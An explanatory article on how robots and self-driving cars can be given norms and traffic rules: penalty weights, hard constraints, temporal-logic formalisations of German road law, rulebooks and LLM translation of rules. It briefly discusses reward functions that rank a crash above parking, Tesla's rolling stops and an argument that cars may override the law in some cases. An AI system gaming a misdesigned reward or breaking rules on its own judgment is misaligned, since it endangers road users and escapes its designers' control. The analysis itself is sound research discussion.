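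In the thesis, Krishnamoorthy describes norms as soft constraints that an agent can violate if it accepts the sanction, and argues that robots that can decide whether to comply are more realistic for long-term use than robots with hard-wired norms. This is reasonable in the tea example, since most people would rather have a robot interrupt one call than wait in the hallway all afternoon. It is less convincing when the norm protects someone who gains nothing from the task, such as a pedestrian who has to step aside for a robot delivering another person's dinner.

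Designers also find it hard to set the penalties. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for cars that learn to drive. Nine of them allowed a comparison between a trip that ends in a crash halfway and leaving the car parked. Seven gave the crash the better score. The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues estimated that none of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and none came from a deployed car. Still, the designers were experts, and a crash should be the easiest event to penalize correctly. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error.

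A simple calculation shows how such errors arise. If a completed trip earns 1 point and a crash loses 100, driving scores better than parking as long as the car completes more than 100 trips per crash. A designer who wants at least 100,000 trips per crash needs a penalty of 100,000, even though a penalty of 100 may look severe next to a reward of 1.

### Larger penalties, constraints and priorities

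Raising the penalties is the simplest reply to the objection, but it can make a robot too cautious. Suppose that whenever the robot passes the open study door, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the dog pushes it inside. With a penalty of 100,000 points, each pass carries an expected penalty of 100 points, so the robot will take a 90-second detour to avoid the door. Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem in cars that learn by trial and error. If the penalty for crashing is too large at the start, the software may correctly estimate that staying still scores better than driving badly, and get stuck not moving. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Gerdes and Thornton warned that very large penalties can also cause numerical problems.

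*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) combines penalties with hard constraints in a planner for a simulated self-driving car. The car gets 1 to 3 penalty points for most violations, such as speeding or entering a street marked "Do not enter". But hard constraints rule out every plan in which the car fails to stop for crossing pedestrians or moves when a school bus has stopped.

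Constraints like these work well when the outcome of each action is certain, as in the simulation. When outcomes are uncertain, almost any movement near people has some chance of breaking a norm, so a constraint that allowed no chance of this would stop the robot from moving. The designer has to choose an acceptable probability, another number that is hard to justify.

Tummala and Inclezan also use priorities. In normal mode their planner first minimises penalty points and then time, and in an emergency it does the reverse. On one trip, the normal plan waits for a school bus, takes 67 time units and incurs no points. The emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points, three for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign and three for each of four speeding violations.

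A strict order like this avoids having to decide how many points a minute is worth, but it can lead to extreme plans. In another emergency, people are crossing at the next junction. The car drives towards them at 85 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, stops for them as the constraint requires, and then continues at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. Because time comes first in an emergency, the planner won't slow the car down to avoid points, however many there are. The constraint doesn't limit the car's speed either, since it covers only the failure to stop, and in the simulation a car going 85 mph can always stop in time. A real car needs well over 100 metres to stop from that speed.

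The researchers mention a compromise in which the planner chooses the plan with the fewest penalty points among those that meet a deadline. This seems better for many services. A hospital can more easily set a ten-minute deadline for a delivery than decide how many minutes a sleeping patient's rest is worth.

Another option is to keep two separate scores. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent by Neufeld that learns to estimate separately how much reward each action will bring and how many norms it will violate. This prevents a large reward from hiding a violation, as it can in a single total. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a later method that teaches agents to follow norms using multi-objective learning, which also keeps goals separate. The designer still has to decide how the agent should choose when one action brings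 more reward and another violates fewer norms. Simply counting violations also gives interrupting a call the same weight as hitting a child.

### Suspending a norm for as short a time as possible

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, also use a Markov decision process, but they focus on norms that a robot cannot keep all at once. They write each norm in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and give it a weight. At each step, the robot chooses an action and decides which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight for that step, so the robot tends to suspend unimportant norms, and only briefly.

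The planner was tested in a simulation of a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let humans get hurt (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot if vacuumed will evaporate in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97. Vacuuming the puddle would cost at least 200, so the robot cleans the other room while it waits.

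In the next scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and at each step there is a one-in-eight chance that a person walks in and gets hurt. Leaving the glass for a single step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up has a cost of only 200, so the robot does that and accepts the damage.

In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The person has a 0.8 chance of still being on the phone when the robot arrives, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the glass is no longer dangerous, and the robot can leave it there. Leaving the room dirty forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for damage, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

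The interruption is clearly right, but leaving the broken glass on the floor permanently is odd, and that choice depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, the dirty room would have a cost of 200 and the whole plan a cost of 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. Few designers would expect such a small change to decide whether a robot sacrifices itself for a clean floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also use a discount factor, so their planner too gives a distant violation less weight than an immediate one.

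In the modular planner, a large enough task reward can outweigh a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method instead satisfies the norms as well as possible first, and a separate algorithm can then pursue the task within the choices that remain. This answers the objection that reward can outweigh a norm, as long as the designer doesn't write the task itself as a norm. The vacuum robot's cleaning duty is written as a norm, but its low weight and the discount keep it from ever outweighing damage to the robot.

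The method does not limit the growth in computation as norms are added. With four norms, the robot has to consider 16 combinations of keeping and suspending them at every step, and with 20 it has to consider more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method soon becomes impractical, even for moderately sized sets of norms.

### Finding out which norms are active

The planner in the 2018 experiments had information that a robot in a real home lacks. It started with a complete list of norms, their penalties and the probability of every outcome, and it could read directly from the simulation whether each norm was active.

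The thesis addresses the last of these problems with a "context tree", a decision tree whose questions about the scene lead to a priority for each norm. The questions that best separate one situation from another come first. Krishnamoorthy built the tree from people's answers in a survey by the same group. The most informative question was whether there is danger. If there isn't, the next question is about the robot's task, and if there is, it is about where the robot is. If time runs out or the robot can't see something, it can use the provisional priorities at the point it has reached in the tree.

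When the robot meets something new, the program substitutes the most similar thing it has data on. A robot that has seen its owner cook, but has never seen a guest do so, treats the guest as it would the owner. This is harmless for cooking, but the robot may need to respond differently when a guest opens the owner's desk.

Krishnamoorthy tested the tree with the planner in four household scenes built in the video game Minecraft. In one, a fire breaks out on the stove as a child enters the kitchen. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child away before putting out the fire, but it starts with the fire if the child goes to the window. The order of the norms therefore depends on the situation, a clear improvement on the fixed priorities of the 2018 planner.

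The game gave the robot a list of the objects and people in the scene, so the robot did not have to recognise a fire or a child from camera images. A separate test on random scenarios showed that the tree needs much less memory and search time than a plain table. That test did not measure how often the tree picks the norms that people would pick. The thesis leaves two problems to future work: planning when the robot can't observe everything that matters, and learning the penalties from how people behave, so that engineers don't have to set them by hand.

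## Writing the German road traffic code as logic

Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote their vacuum robot's four norms themselves, so they could choose wording that suited a computer. A driverless car has to follow rules that a legislature wrote for human drivers, and someone has to translate them into a form software can check. Some of the most detailed translations cover Germany's road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* or StVO.

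Under Section 4(1) of the code, as quoted in BG Verkehr's *Abstand halten*, the gap to the vehicle ahead must "as a rule" be large enough for a driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. Drivers often ignore this. UDV, the accident research body of Germany's insurers, attributes about 30 percent of motorway crashes in 2022 to following too closely, up from about 20 percent in 2010.

Section 4(1) doesn't give the required gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, although the code does so elsewhere. According to Haufe's *§§ 1 - 35 I. Allgemeine Verkehrsregeln*, a vehicle that is allowed to drive in wintry weather without winter tyres must keep a gap in metres of at least half its speedometer reading in km/h. At 50 km/h, the maximum speed for such a vehicle in those conditions, the gap must be at least 25 metres. A programmer could copy this rule almost word for word, but section 4(1) takes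 more work.

### From a sentence to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), translate German motorway rules in four steps:

1. They collect the legal sources for a rule. For the safe distance, these are section 4(1) and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. For several other rules they also use a legal commentary and court decisions.
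2. They restate the rule in precise everyday language, including the situations in which it applies, so that lawyers can check it.
3. They define the predicates the rule needs, such as "the other car is in the same lane".
4. They combine the predicates into a formula.

Section 4(1) produces two formulas, because it also restricts when the driver in front may brake.

Ordinary logic can express that a car is too close at one moment, but traffic rules often concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic adds operators for this:

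| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G, "always" | True now and at every later moment | Always: the car is not reversing |
| F, "eventually" | True at some moment from now on | Eventually: the car on the ramp joins the motorway |
| F[0,t], "within t seconds" | True at some moment in the next t seconds | Within 3 seconds: the gap is safe again |
| O[0,t], "once in the last t seconds" | True at some moment in the past t seconds | Once in the last 3 seconds: a car cut in |
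| P, "previously" | True at the moment just before this one | Previously: the light was green |

Versions with time limits, like those in the third and fourth rows, belong to metric temporal logic, which Maierhofer and colleagues use. Manas and colleagues explain that a related language, signal temporal logic, also measures how well a car keeps a rule. Signal temporal logic can therefore distinguish a gap one metre short from one twenty metres short.

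In these formulas, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". A first attempt at the distance rule would be:

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ⇒ keeps_safe_distance)

The rule requires the car to keep a safe distance at every moment from any vehicle ahead of it in the same lane. The software checks this for every vehicle within sensor range, but it still needs a definition of "safe".

### How long is a safe distance?

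Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². The car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and suddenly brakes at 10 m/s². The car behind takes 0.3 seconds to react.

During the reaction time it covers 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a rate a takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The car behind therefore needs another 30²/16 = 56.25 metres. The car ahead also keeps moving while it brakes, and covers 25²/20 = 31.25 metres. The gap has to make up the difference:

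safe distance = v × t + v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) = 9 + 56.25 − 31.25 = 34 metres

Section 4(1) does not specify the braking rates or reaction times used in this calculation. If the driver takes one second to react, the safe distance increases to 55 metres.

The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) works out when this happens. Suppose a car at 30 m/s can brake at 10 m/s² and reacts instantly, and the truck ahead is travelling at 22 m/s and brakes at only 5 m/s². The car needs 45 metres to stop and the truck 48.4, so the formula gives a negative distance and any gap would pass. But the car is 8 m/s faster when both begin to brake, so if the gap is 5 metres, it hits the truck in less than a second, while both are still moving.

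Collisions like this are possible if the car behind is faster, brakes harder and would stop first. The gap then has to be more than

(v − v_lead)²/(2 × (a − a_lead)) = 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres

Rizaldi and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision would follow. The proof assumes a reaction time of zero and steady braking. Real brakes and wet roads may not match these assumptions, and a proof about the formula cannot establish that they do. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid the problem with the truck by assuming that the vehicle ahead can always brake harder. The simple formula is then sufficient, but the gap behind trucks is longer.

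### When another car cuts in

Suppose our car is travelling at 30 m/s on a clear road when another car, at 25 m/s, merges 20 metres ahead of it. The safe distance is 34 metres, so our car breaks the simple rule at once, although its driver has done nothing wrong. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore add an exception:

G(same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance)

The expression after O is true at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but a moment earlier was not. The distance rule therefore doesn't apply if a cut-in began within the last three seconds. Without the part with P, the three seconds would restart at every moment the other car was still crossing the line, so a slow merge would prolong the exception.

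The table shows the check when our car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment the other car cuts in. The safe-distance formula uses the same braking rates and reaction time as in the first example.

| Time since the cut-in began | Our speed | Gap | Safe distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m | 34 m | Too close, but excused |
| 1 s | 28 m/s | 16 m | 26 m | Too close, but excused |
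| 2 s | 26 m/s | 14 m | 19 m | Too close, but excused |
| 3 s | 24 m/s | 14 m | 12 m | Safe |

The gap shrinks at first, but the safe distance shrinks faster because it depends on the square of our speed. Gentle braking is therefore enough to restore a safe gap in time.

But the exception doesn't require our car to brake. The car could continue at 30 m/s for three seconds and come within 5 metres of the other car before violating the formula, which a judge would probably call careless.

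The three seconds are also the researchers' choice. German courts do consider how long a driver kept too short a gap. Drivers sometimes argue that a tailgater pushed them forward, but according to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, this usually fails because police video shows a short gap over at least 300 to 400 metres, which takes 10 to 13 seconds at 30 m/s. That reasoning might allow an excuse for a driver who is under such pressure only for a moment, but the formula has no exception for tailgaters.

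### The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its distance rule is similar but more pessimistic about the car behind, which may still be accelerating during its reaction time and may then brake only moderately:

RSS distance = v × t + ½ × c × t² + (v + c × t)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2a_lead)

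Here c is the car's highest acceleration and b is the braking rate it commits to. With c at 3 m/s² and the other values from the first example, the distance is about 38 metres instead of 34. b has a much larger effect. If the car commits to braking at only 4 m/s², to avoid surprising the driver behind it, the distance rises to about 97 metres. On a busy motorway, other cars would constantly merge into a gap that large.

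RSS also specifies what a car must do when the gap becomes too short. After the reaction time, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. This requirement closes the loophole in the German formula, which allows a car to do nothing for three seconds.

Engineers also use the RSS distance for testing. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses it in formulas that describe critical situations on highways, such as disturbances by other traffic.

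Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), object that RSS has no legal basis because it is not derived from national law. The objection is fair if RSS is used to prove that a car drives legally. But it is weaker for the safe distance, since section 4(1) sets no braking rates either, and engineers have to choose them in both cases.

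### Nine motorway rules

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised nine motorway rules in a 2020 paper and tested eight of them on drone recordings of German motorways. They evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't impede traffic by driving too slowly | 99.8% |
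| Don't stop, except in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle | 100% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, with some exceptions | 99.2% |
| Don't make U-turns or reverse | 100% |
| Leave room for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The three perfect scores show that these formulas raised no false alarms, but they show little about the drivers because the relevant situations did not occur in the recordings.

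The result for safe distance looks poor even though the test was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. Under these assumptions, two cars at 30 m/s need only about 11 metres between them. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, they would need 32 metres, and even fewer drivers would have passed. Some of the violations may come from drivers about to overtake. A car at 36 m/s needs to stay about 53 metres behind a truck at 22 m/s, and many drivers get closer than that before changing lanes.

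The last row shows how far ordinary driving is from the written rules, but it doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of drivers were dangerous, because a vehicle fails even if it breaks a rule for a single moment. A network trained to imitate these drivers would learn many of the same violations, as with Tesla's rolling stops. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that a driverless car could obey the rules strictly and still fit into traffic, because it reacts faster and needs a shorter gap.

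To check these rules, the researchers also had to define everyday words numerically. Their software treats traffic as congested if at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less. Braking is "abrupt" if it is harder than 2 m/s². A car may pass slow traffic on its left at a "slightly higher speed", defined as less than 20 km/h faster. Users can change all these values.

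The ninth rule forbids a car to move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join the motorway from a ramp. The recordings contained no ramps, so the researchers tested this rule on a separate scenario, in which one vehicle broke it. Its formula uses "eventually" to express that the vehicle on the ramp will join the motorway. When checking a recording, the software can look at what happened next, but a car on the road has to predict it, and a wrong prediction would make the check wrong even if the formula were correct.

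Tests on recordings can also expose errors in the formalisation. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll translated rules for dual carriageways and found mistakes in their predicates through such tests.

### Five intersection rules

The 2022 paper extends the method to stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first at unsigned intersections. Several of these rules forbid endangering another vehicle, which the formulas define in measurable terms. For example, a car endangers another if it makes the other car brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres, or if it is still in the other car's path one second before that car arrives.

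At two real intersections with priority signs, almost all drivers gave way as the rules require. About 90 percent complied with the stop sign rule, which is low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Most of the vehicles that broke the rule rolled past the sign at low speed, and some stopped on the line or just after it. The formula requires a car to stand still before the line for three seconds, so a driver who stopped completely for two would also violate it. In simulated traffic, about 18 percent of vehicles broke the traffic light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

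The researchers also built test scenes by hand for every rule, to cover situations that might be missing from the recordings and simulations. But they left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, police officers' signals and blocked views, which are among the hardest things a driverless taxi has to handle at an intersection. For example, the formulas would not have covered the collision in which a Waymo car lost sight of an officer directing traffic.

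### What resists translation

In *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) examined Dutch traffic law to find out what a car would need to comply. He found traffic law rather precise compared with other areas of law, because road users have to coordinate quickly. Some rules translate well, such as the duty to be able to stop within the distance the driver can see is clear. Maierhofer and colleagues include a similar limit in their speed rule.

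Other rules contain open-textured terms. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. Prakken illustrates "impede" with a Google car that California police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone while a queue built up behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph there for safety. In the German motorway formulas, a car without a slow vehicle ahead impedes traffic if it drives at least 15 m/s slower than it could. That threshold may suit a motorway, but 35 mph is only 15.6 m/s, so a car on the California street would have to be almost stationary to break the rule. An engineer needs a different threshold for each kind of road, and probably for each traffic situation.

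Exceptions are harder to formalize when they depend on the purpose of a rule. A programmer can write an exception for cut-ins because it describes a definite event. But Article 5 also works as an unwritten exception to every specific rule, since a driver must not do something that is normally allowed, or even required, if it would cause danger. German courts reason similarly about the solid white line in the middle of a road. A vehicle's cargo normally may not stick out over the line, but properly stowed cargo may if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. The courts are weighing one danger against another, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. The words "as a rule" in section 4(1) also allow exceptions without naming them.

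Some terms are clear to people but hard to apply using sensor data. Dutch road users may not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions, so a car needs to recognise both. It should also adjust its speed to the weather, busy shopping streets and local habits. A Dutch court remarked, for example, that cyclists in Amsterdam often ride in the dark without lights. Prakken cites a report that Google's car at the time detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels and would not notice a police officer waving at it to stop. Recognition has since improved, but Waymo's collision shows that the problem remains.

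Prakken concludes that cars should be "rule-guided" and not "rule-governed", meaning that the law is one factor in a decision and other factors sometimes override it. His examples are driving slightly over the speed limit in a line of cars doing the same, and crossing into another lane to pass a stationary vehicle when this is illegal but no one is coming. I find the second example more convincing, because a car that stayed behind the vehicle could block the road for hours. The first comes close to Tesla's argument for rolling stops. Prakken points out that in either case the designer still has to specify what the law requires before deciding when to depart from it.

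He also expected that such cars would have less need to explain their decisions than other legal software, since their main aim is to behave acceptably. Regulators have nonetheless demanded explanations, as California's notices of noncompliance and NHTSA's questions to Tesla show. Formal rules help here because a record can show which formula a car broke, when it did so, and which predicate was responsible. Each formula by Maierhofer and colleagues also cites the section of the code it is based on, so engineers know which formulas to revise when the law changes.

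### Language models as translators

Translating a whole traffic code by hand would take engineers and lawyers years of work, so researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) write in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that most earlier systems still needed people to resolve ambiguities and add missing context. They wanted to remove the need for this human help.

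Their method translates a rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. A single prompt takes the model through four stages, shown here for a ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line:

1. The model picks out the parts of the rule: who acts (a driver), what they do (overtake), how (by using the oncoming lane), when the rule applies, and whether it is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It also lists facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
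2. It describes the scene in ordinary language, with a slower vehicle ahead and a driver who would have to cross the line to pass it.
3. It turns the description into Prolog predicates, such as solid_white(Line), and explains the result briefly.
4. It puts the rule, the scene, the code and the explanation into a standard format that a person can review.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to test the four-stage method on 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. For comparison, they had the same model translate the rules without the four stages, guided by 19 worked examples, once from ordinary English and once from a simplified, more regular English.

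| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 of 20 | 25% |
| Ordinary English with examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Simplified English with examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |

The four-stage method avoided some plain logical errors. For a lane marked for traffic going straight on or turning left, it correctly used "or", whereas translation from ordinary English produced "and".

But the test is small. The four-stage method got four rules right that the ordinary-English method got wrong, and the reverse happened on one rule. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in three out of eight such tests. All 20 rules concern the same road marking, so the error rate could be quite different for speed limits or right of way. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

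All three methods failed on the same three rules. The first forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line, and the translations didn't link the ban to the narrow lane. Under the second, crossing the line doesn't in itself violate a separate ban on overtaking. The third allows a pedestrian to trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The second and third rules don't directly tell a driver what to do, which may be why they fit poorly into a format built around obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

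Some translations that count as correct would still be of little use in a car. When a rule mentions a safe distance, the model often writes safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) and leaves it undefined. This matches the legal text but leaves out the braking rates, the reaction time and the proof about collisions. Prolog also has no built-in temporal operators, so an instruction to stop until the light turns green tends to become a permanent ban. The translations also did not consistently establish which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Zin and colleagues suggest adding defeasible logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one.

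People still have to check the translations, because the researchers could only tell the 15 good ones from the five bad ones by grading each by hand. At the same error rate, 200 rules would produce about 50 wrong translations, and a lawyer would have to read all 200 to find them. Checking may still be faster than writing the translations from scratch, but the study did not measure the time. The model can also invent new predicates, so someone has to make sure that two names don't stand for the same thing.

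Part of the checking can be automated. A 2025 method by English and colleagues forces a model to follow the grammar of temporal logic. This should prevent malformed formulas, but not grammatical formulas with the wrong meaning, such as one that uses "and" in place of "or".

A language model can also interpret the law while the car is driving. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the relevant traffic law and has a language model advise the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the model reads the law and concludes that the car should stop. This avoids translating the code in advance and makes it easier to drive in places with different laws. However, if the model misreads the law, the mistake affects the car before any lawyer can catch it.

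*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses logic to guard against this kind of mistake. A language model suggests several driving actions, such as staying in the lane and braking, and ranks them from best to worst. The software turns each action into a temporal logic formula, adds the formalised traffic rules, and calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying all of them. If the car has no such option at some moment in the planning period, the software rejects the action and tries the next. If every action fails, or the model answers too late, the car follows a prepared emergency plan. The guarantee depends on correct predictions of other traffic, and the check covers only rules that someone has translated into logic.

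## Ranking traffic rules that cannot all be kept

A delivery van has stopped in a narrow street, and a driverless car comes up behind it. The car can cross the solid centre line, which is illegal, squeeze past within its lane, so close that an opening van door might hit it, or wait and hold up everyone behind. Rules written in temporal logic let the car's software recognise each of these violations, but not decide which one to commit.

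Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a format for making this decision, which they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that scores every possible plan by how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. No plan is forbidden, because the car must still choose the least bad option when every option is bad.

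### How badly does a plan break a rule?

The score matters most when the car can't avoid breaking the rule. For example, if the score for a 45 km/h speed limit is 0 below the limit and 1 above it, a car that has to speed has no reason to speed only a little. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed.

These two measures can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and the planner must choose between driving at 46 km/h for ten seconds and at 90 km/h for two. The first measure counts only the seconds over the limit, so the scores are 10 and 2, and the planner would choose 90 km/h. The second multiplies those seconds by the excess speed, so the scores are 10 × 1 = 10 and 2 × 45 = 90, and the planner would choose 46 km/h.

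One proposal is to measure the severity of a collision with a person by the kinetic energy it transfers to their body. A car that can't avoid hitting someone would then slow down as much as it can before impact.

### Three ways to deal with the van

A planner can use the ranking to compare plans lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. It first compares two plans on the highest-ranked rule and chooses the one with the lower score. It compares them on the next rule only if they tie.

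The table gives invented scores for the three plans, with the highest-ranked rule first. The last row converts the scores to penalty points and adds them up, counting 1 point per missing centimetre, 10 per second over the line and 1 per second of delay.

| Rule and measure | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 metre from the van (centimetres missing) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Stay behind the solid line (seconds over it) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
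| Don't hold up traffic (seconds of delay) | 180 | 5 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 180 | 65 | 43 |

The car waits if the planner uses the ranking, but crosses the line if it uses the weighted sum. Under the ranking, squeezing past does worse than waiting on the first rule and crossing the line does worse on the second, so the delay never affects the choice.

The two methods also respond differently to the length of the delay. If the van is going to leave after 30 seconds, the sum for waiting is only 30, so waiting becomes the best choice. Under the ranking, the car waits however long the van stays.

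Each of the three plans is best under some order of the same three rules. If the duty not to hold up traffic ranks above the rule against crossing the solid line, the car crosses the line. If the solid-line rule comes first, followed by the duty not to hold up traffic and then the gap to the van, the car squeezes past the van. Waymo's fix for its taxis at school buses also swapped the order of two norms.

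### Leaving some rules unranked

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it scores better. If neither plan passes this test against the other, the rulebook does not determine which to choose.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, pass it inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary to go round it by a shorter or longer path. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between these two, but are not ranked against each other. Under this rulebook, stopping is the worst plan, and the shorter way round is better than the longer one. Passing inside the lane breaks the clearance rule and going round breaks the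 lane rule, so neither plan is better than the other.

Ranking the two rules later can settle whether a car should keep its distance from a stationary vehicle or stay in its lane. The planner for nuTonomy's test car, a Renault Zoe, chose a path over the lane boundary when the researchers ranked clearance first, but stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle when they ranked the lane rule first.

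The researchers leave gaps in the ranking so that a government can fix the priorities that matter most and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that three kinds of change never reverse a preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging two rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A country could therefore publish a base rulebook for its states to extend. This works less well for a new law that belongs near the top, because adding a rule there can reverse existing preferences.

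### Turning the ranking into a single number

Planning with ranked rules takes a lot of computation because the usual method solves a separate problem for each rule. It finds the smallest possible violation of the highest rule, then the smallest violation of the second rule among the plans that achieve that minimum, and so on down the list. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) instead combine all the violation scores into one number, so the planner has only one problem to solve.

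Each rule is written in signal temporal logic, and the planner sorts each measured violation into one of a limited number of levels, where 0 means no violation. It then combines the levels like the digits of a number, with the highest-priority rule on the left. A violation of that rule therefore outweighs any combination of violations of the lower rules, just as the 3 in 305 outweighs anything the other two digits could add.

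Their example also has a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. Avoiding collisions comes first and has two levels (0 or 1), making progress comes second with seven levels (0 to 6), and staying in the lane comes last with four (0 to 3). In binary these take one, three and two digits, which gives:

total = 32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

The lane level adds at most 3, which is less than a single level of progress adds. Lane and progress together add at most 27, which is less than a collision adds.

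| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the vehicle and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass it without returning to the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass it, get furthest, and don't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The total is a weighted sum, but its weights follow from the number of levels, so nobody has to set them by hand.

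To find a plan with a low total, the software starts from a rough plan for the next three seconds. It scores 1,000 random variations of the steering and acceleration, then shifts the plan towards the better ones. It does this 20 times, with smaller and fewer variations towards the end, and keeps the best plan it found.

### Tests in simulated traffic

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. They ranked 12 rules, with the vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance at the top and passenger comfort and the schedule at the bottom.

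The planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the older method, which handles one rule at a time. The older method found no plan in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods' plans were nearly equally good. The failures come from the search, since a ranking doesn't rule out any plan completely. In this comparison, the older method used the same random sampling as the planner and discarded every sample that did worse on a higher-ranked rule, so it could easily run out of samples. A different search might fail less often.

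The new planner always returns a plan, but not always the best one. The researchers compared its search with five others that also minimise the single total. It did at least as well as each of them in 74 to 93 percent of the scenarios, so the strongest of the five found a better plan in about a quarter. These figures compare totals, so they don't show how often the simulated car broke any particular rule.

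The planner is also still too slow for how the researchers used it. Their simulated car makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but computing each plan takes 0.38 seconds, even on a powerful workstation. They have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

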